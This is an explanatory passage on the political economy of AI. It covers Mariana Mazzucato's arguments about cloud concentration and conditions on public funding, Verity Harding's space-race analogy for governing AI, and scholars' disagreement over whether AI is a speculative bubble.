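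Mazzucato now applies her argument about the internet to AI. In *Resisting digital feudalism* (2025), an essay republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles, she warns that even a free model would have to run on the computers of a few cloud companies. She wants governments to shape the market early instead of only regulating it afterwards, with publicly governed computing, chips and data in Europe. The evidence on concentration supports her point about the cloud better than her suggestion that DeepSeek's efficiency might weaken the cloud companies' dominance, since their combined share has changed little.

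Mazzucato argued in September 2026 that taxpayers bore the early risks of AI and so are entitled to a say in how companies use it. She proposes that public institutions keep shares, licences or ownership of data, and points to the CHIPS Act as a model for attaching conditions to public money. The act barred companies from spending its grants on buying back their own shares, and required recipients with projects over $150 million to share profits above a threshold. Advocates of faster building in the "abundance" movement say such conditions slow investment. Mazzucato concedes that too many conditions can stifle it.

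The historical argument gives governments a weak claim on existing models. Most of the early researchers published their work with no conditions on its use, which is part of what made it valuable. Governments are in a much better position to set terms for new funding, including the tax relief that data centres now receive.

Verity Harding, DeepMind's former head of policy, used the space race and the early internet to argue in a book that democracies can still direct AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a review of the book, says she exaggerates in calling AI, like space in the 1950s, "a blank sheet for global norms". The comparison has another weakness. When governments negotiated the rules for space, only they could reach it, so they were bargaining over their own programmes. Any agreement on AI would have to bind companies that have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

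Scholars of speculation disagree about how to classify AI. Goldfarb told Wired in October 2025 that AI met the conditions he and Kirsch had identified for a bubble. In 2024, Perez argued that AI is a stage of the computing revolution that began in the 1970s, not a new revolution. If she is right, her theory gives little reason to expect a crash in AI shares to start a new period of wide and cheap use, because the computing revolution has already had its crash.
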